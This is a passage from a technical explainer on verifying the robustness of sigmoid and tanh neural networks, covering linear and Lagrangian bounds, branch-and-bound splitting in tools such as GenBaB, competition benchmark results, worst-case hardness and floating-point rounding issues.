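gives f(x) ≤ −0.110 − 0.024x. On the interval from −1 to 1 this is at most −0.086, so the network is robust. The lines do better than the crude bound of 0.853 because they are functions of x, and the two units' responses to x almost cancel.

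A verifier needs an interval for every weighted sum before it can choose the lines that bound each sigmoid. It computes these intervals by treating each hidden unit in turn as the output. In deeper layers the intervals are already too wide, which makes the lines looser.

For an input x between −1 and 1, the units σ(2x) and σ(−2x) always sum to 1. Using the lines from the table, a verifier can show only that their sum s is within 0.055 of 1. Intervals without lines would allow an error of 0.76. If a unit in the second layer computes σ(10(s − 1)), its true output is always ½, but the verifier using lines has to allow anything from 0.37 to 0.63. A third layer that subtracts ½, multiplies by 10 and applies σ widens this range to between 0.21 and 0.79, and a fourth such layer widens it to between 0.05 and 0.95, even if these layers add no error of their own. The slope of σ is at most ¼, so a weight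 of 10 can multiply an error by up to 2.5 at every layer.

### A bound that can stop at any time

The method that Dvijotham and colleagues published in 2018 doesn't draw lines. It allows the network's equations to fail and charges a price for each failure. For the one-input network, the verifier treats x, z₁ and z₂ as independent variables and maximizes

σ(z₁) + 1.05·σ(z₂) − 1.1 + μ₁(6x − 3 − z₁) + μ₂(−6x − 3 − z₂),

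with x between −1 and 1, and z₁ and z₂ between −9 and 3. For every real input both brackets are 0 and the expression equals f. Its maximum over all choices of x, z₁ and z₂ is therefore at least the maximum of f, whatever the prices μ₁ and μ₂ are.

Once multipliers replace the equations, each variable can be maximized separately. If both multipliers equal μ, then x cancels, leaving σ(z₁) − μz₁ and 1.05·σ(z₂) − μz₂ to maximize. Each maximum is either at an end of the variable's interval or at a point where the slope of the sigmoid term equals μ.

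| Price μ | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.853 |
| 0.05 | 0.253 |
| 0.08 | −0.084 |
| 0.0804 | −0.089 |

A Lagrange multiplier of μ = 0 gives the crude bound. The verifier then adjusts μ step by step to lower the bound, and it can stop at μ = 0.08, where the bound is already negative. The best μ gives a bound of −0.089, the same as the concave envelopes gave for this network.

Deeper networks need a Lagrange multiplier for every equation. *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) gives the general form of the bound, with one set of multipliers for the weighted sums and another for the activations. The bound is convex in the multipliers, so searching for good ones is much easier than searching for the worst input. But even the best multipliers can leave a gap between the bound and the true maximum.

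Stopping early matters when time per input is limited. According to *Lagrangian Decomposition for Neural Network Verification* (2020), most standard methods based on linear programs return a valid bound only if they solve the program to optimality. The paper gives a different dual that also allows early stopping and is in general at least as tight as the 2018 dual.

### Splitting a neuron's interval

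When the first bound is inconclusive, a verifier can split the problem into cases. It picks a hidden unit and a point p inside the interval for that unit's weighted sum z, and treats z ≤ p and z ≥ p separately. Each case has a shorter interval, so the lines that bound the sigmoid are tighter.

The condition z ≤ p also excludes some inputs, but redrawing the lines alone does not use this fact. *Closing the Loop* (2026) describes how α,β-CROWN uses it. If z ≤ p, then p − z is never negative, so adding β(p − z) to f for some β ≥ 0 cannot lower f. Any upper bound on the sum is therefore also an upper bound on f. The added term changes the coefficients of the inputs, and the verifier adjusts β together with the slopes of the lines to make the bound as low as possible.

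The only sensible place to split a ReLU unit is at 0, where its two straight pieces meet. Once every unit is split, linear programs solve the remaining cases exactly. A sigmoid has no straight pieces, and the choice of split point affects how closely lines can bound it. On the interval from −9 to 3, the line that bounds the sigmoid from above is up to 0.448 above the curve. Splitting at 0 reduces this maximum gap to 0.287, while splitting at −3 instead reduces it to 0.125.

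A sigmoid stays curved however finely it is split, so linear bounds on the pieces always leave some error. On an interval of width d, the curve can be up to about 0.012d² from its chord, so halving a short interval divides the error by about four. In the earlier example of a tie, σ(x) + σ(−x) − 1 on the interval from −2 to 2, the linear bounds give an upper bound of 0.055 with one piece, and 0.041, 0.012 and 0.003 with two, four and eight equal pieces. The bound never reaches 0, so the verifier never finishes. Branch and bound on sigmoid units is therefore guaranteed to finish only if the verifier allows a tolerance, as in the δ-decision procedure of Gao, Avigad and Clarke.

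*Neural Network Verification with Branch-and-Bound for General Nonlinearities* (Shi, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduced GenBaB, the part of α,β-CROWN that splits units other than ReLU. Before verification starts, GenBaB computes the best splitting point for many possible intervals and stores the results in a table. The best point minimizes the total area between the upper and lower lines of the two pieces. Building the table took 49 seconds for a sigmoid network and 55 seconds for a tanh network, and GenBaB reuses the same table for every input.

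GenBaB also chooses which unit to split. Computing the full bound for every split would take too long, so it estimates each bound from lines it saved during the first pass, which express each weighted sum directly in terms of the inputs. The choice of unit mattered much more than the splitting point. On a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 units, a simpler rule that always split in the middle verified 34 of 100 selected images. GenBaB's choice of unit raised this to 57, and its table of splitting points added one more.

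### Results on sigmoid and tanh networks

Shi and colleagues tested GenBaB on the first 100 test images of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, with a time limit of 300 seconds for branch and bound. The last column below gives the number of images for which an attack found no adversarial example. No sound verifier can verify more images than this.

| Network | Radius ε | Proved without splitting | Proved with splitting | Not ruled out by attack |
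|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, 6 × 100 units | 0.015 | 62 | 71 | 93 |
| Sigmoid, 6 × 200 | 0.012 | 81 | 83 | 99 |
| Sigmoid, 9 × 100 | 0.015 | 62 | 62 | 92 |
| Sigmoid, small convolutional | 0.014 | 84 | 92 | 97 |
| Tanh, 6 × 100 | 0.006 | 65 | 65 | 94 |
| Tanh, 6 × 200 | 0.002 | 72 | 78 | 97 |
| Tanh, 9 × 100 | 0.006 | 58 | 59 | 96 |
| Tanh, small convolutional | 0.005 | 69 | 75 | 98 |

The deepest networks gained almost nothing from splitting. Shi and colleagues attribute this to initial bounds that were already too loose on the remaining images. For the sigmoid network with nine layers, 30 images stayed undecided. An earlier verifier had reported proving this network robust on 96 images, but an attack had found adversarial examples for all but 92 images, so at least four of those proofs must be wrong.

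Splitting helped more on CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs, from which Shi and colleagues removed the images that were easy to verify or attack. At ε = 1/255, splitting raised the number of images verified, out of 100, from 28 to 58 for a sigmoid network with four layers of 100 units, and from 16 to 24 for one with 500 units per layer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) is the most detailed recent comparison of tools, though there may be newer figures, since the competition's next results were scheduled for July 2026. None of the scored benchmarks in 2025 consisted only of sigmoid or tanh units. Four mixed sigmoids with ReLU, and one of these also contained trigonometric functions.

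| Benchmark | Task | Instances | α,β-CROWN | NeuralSAT | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| dist-shift | Digits under realistic distortions | 72 | 72 | 72 | 71 |
| nn4sys | Database and video-streaming predictions | 194 | 194 | 120 | 40 |
| ml4acopf | Plans for a power grid | 69 | 63 | did not enter | 39 |
| yolo | Object detection | 72 | 61 | 52 | 40 |

The dist-shift networks have between 342,000 and 855,000 parameters, and the largest nn4sys network has 37 million. These sizes are a poor guide to how many sigmoids a verifier can handle, because the networks contain many ReLU units and each benchmark checks a different kind of property. In ml4acopf, for example, the trained network consists of ReLU units, and the sigmoids appear only in a second part that measures how far the plan the network outputs violates the grid's constraints.

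The time limit differed between benchmarks, but the limits for all instances in a benchmark could total at most six hours. That averages at most 111 seconds per instance for nn4sys and about five minutes for the other three. An unsolved instance did not necessarily time out, since the scoring treated timeouts, crashes and answers of "unknown" alike. Another tool, NNV, scored 71 of 72 on yolo, but this figure may not be comparable with the others because NNV uses a statistical method for some large networks, which gives only probabilistic guarantees.

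In *Efficient Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions with Smooth Nonlinear Activations*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report that tanh networks that certify the safety of a controlled system are still challenging to verify.

### Benchmark results and worst-case hardness

An NP-hardness proof concerns an unlimited family of networks, so it doesn't establish how hard any one trained network is to verify. The networks in the 3SAT reduction are also very different from trained ones. In the example with three variables, the weights were 76 and each input could vary over its whole range, so the weighted sums varied over intervals of width 76 or more. If a trained unit has input weights whose absolute values total 50, and ε is 1/255, its weighted sum varies over an interval of width 0.39. A chord across that interval differs from the sigmoid curve by less than 0.002.

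The construction used to prove hardness can also produce easy instances. The 2025 competition included a benchmark called sat-relu, with 100 networks built from random 3SAT formulas of 2 to 100 variables. Each network has one hidden layer of ReLU units, two for every variable and one for every clause, like the sigmoid network in the reduction. Three tools, including α,β-CROWN, solved all 100 instances. PyRAT found violations in all 50 networks built from satisfiable formulas but verified only 9 of the 50 built from unsatisfiable ones, which fits the difference between NP and coNP. The competition had no sigmoid version of this benchmark.

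A timeout does not show that an instance is hard, because a different algorithm may solve it. Adding splitting to α,β-CROWN roughly doubled the number of CIFAR-10 images it verified for one network. In the nn4sys benchmark, α,β-CROWN solved 154 instances that PyRAT left unsolved.

The theory explains why the tools all face the same kind of growth. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) describes how repeated splitting makes the search tree grow exponentially, and how verifiers control this growth with tighter bounds and rules for discarding cases. Such improvements can make many practical instances easy, but not every instance unless P equals NP.

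### Training networks that are easier to verify

Developers can also train the network to be easier to verify. Shi and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on adversarial examples, because ordinarily trained networks are so vulnerable that verification would succeed only for a much smaller ε. Another method, interval bound propagation, computes an interval for every unit during training and penalizes the worst score these intervals allow. The network then learns weights for which even crude bounds are fairly tight. For a sigmoid unit, halving the input weights halves the width of its interval and divides the error of a chord by about four, if the interval is short.

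Wang and colleagues proved that networks with accurate interval bounds exist, but not that training will find them. If developers replace a network with one trained to have such bounds, a proof about the new network does not apply to the old one. Verifiers' high success rates on networks trained this way are therefore weak evidence of how well they would handle networks trained only for accuracy.

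### Floating-point arithmetic

In complexity theory, exact verification concerns a function of real numbers. A deployed network rounds after almost every operation, so it computes a slightly different function. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that verifiers that are sound for the full-precision network are verifying the wrong function.

Rounding can change whether a sigmoid network is robust. Suppose the rival label has the score σ(x), the original label has the constant score σ(18), and x may range from 0 to 20. Over the real numbers, x = 20 is a violation, because σ(20) is larger than σ(18) by about 10⁻⁸. In single precision, the standard 32-bit format, both values round to 1, so the scores tie and the label stays the same. A verifier that uses exact real arithmetic would correctly report the violation for the real-valued network, even though it doesn't occur in the network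 deployed in single precision.

The order of operations matters too. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 leaves it unchanged, so 16,777,216 + 1 − 16,777,216 is 0 if the addition comes first and 1 if the subtraction does. Different processors may add the same terms in different orders. In the 2025 competition, Kaulen and colleagues found inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They therefore scored the tools twice, once strictly and once with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶.

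The second scoring changed some results considerably. One benchmark consisted of 50 ReLU instances with deliberately hidden violations, so any claim of robustness was false. NeuralSAT made 12 such claims and the tool CORA made 18. All 30 were accepted under the strict scoring but counted as errors under the scoring with a tolerance. The benchmark's designers consider such a false claim a likely sign of a bug in the verifier, so rounding may not be the only cause.

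Verifiers usually run in floating-point arithmetic, so a bound computed as −10⁻⁹ may be above 0 in exact arithmetic. PyRAT's developers state that its bounds account for rounding. This keeps the verifier's rounding errors from invalidating a proof about the real-valued network, but a proof about the deployed network must also account for that network's own rounding errors.

One could instead verify the program that runs the network. It has finitely many possible inputs, so this problem is decidable regardless of the answer to Tarski's question. A computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of a single 32-bit input, but it cannot try every possible image with hundreds of pixels. Tools for verifying ordinary software can reason about floating-point code without trying every input. However, *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) reports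 that these tools do not scale well to large networks, and that some practitioners fall back on real-valued models or on testing alone.
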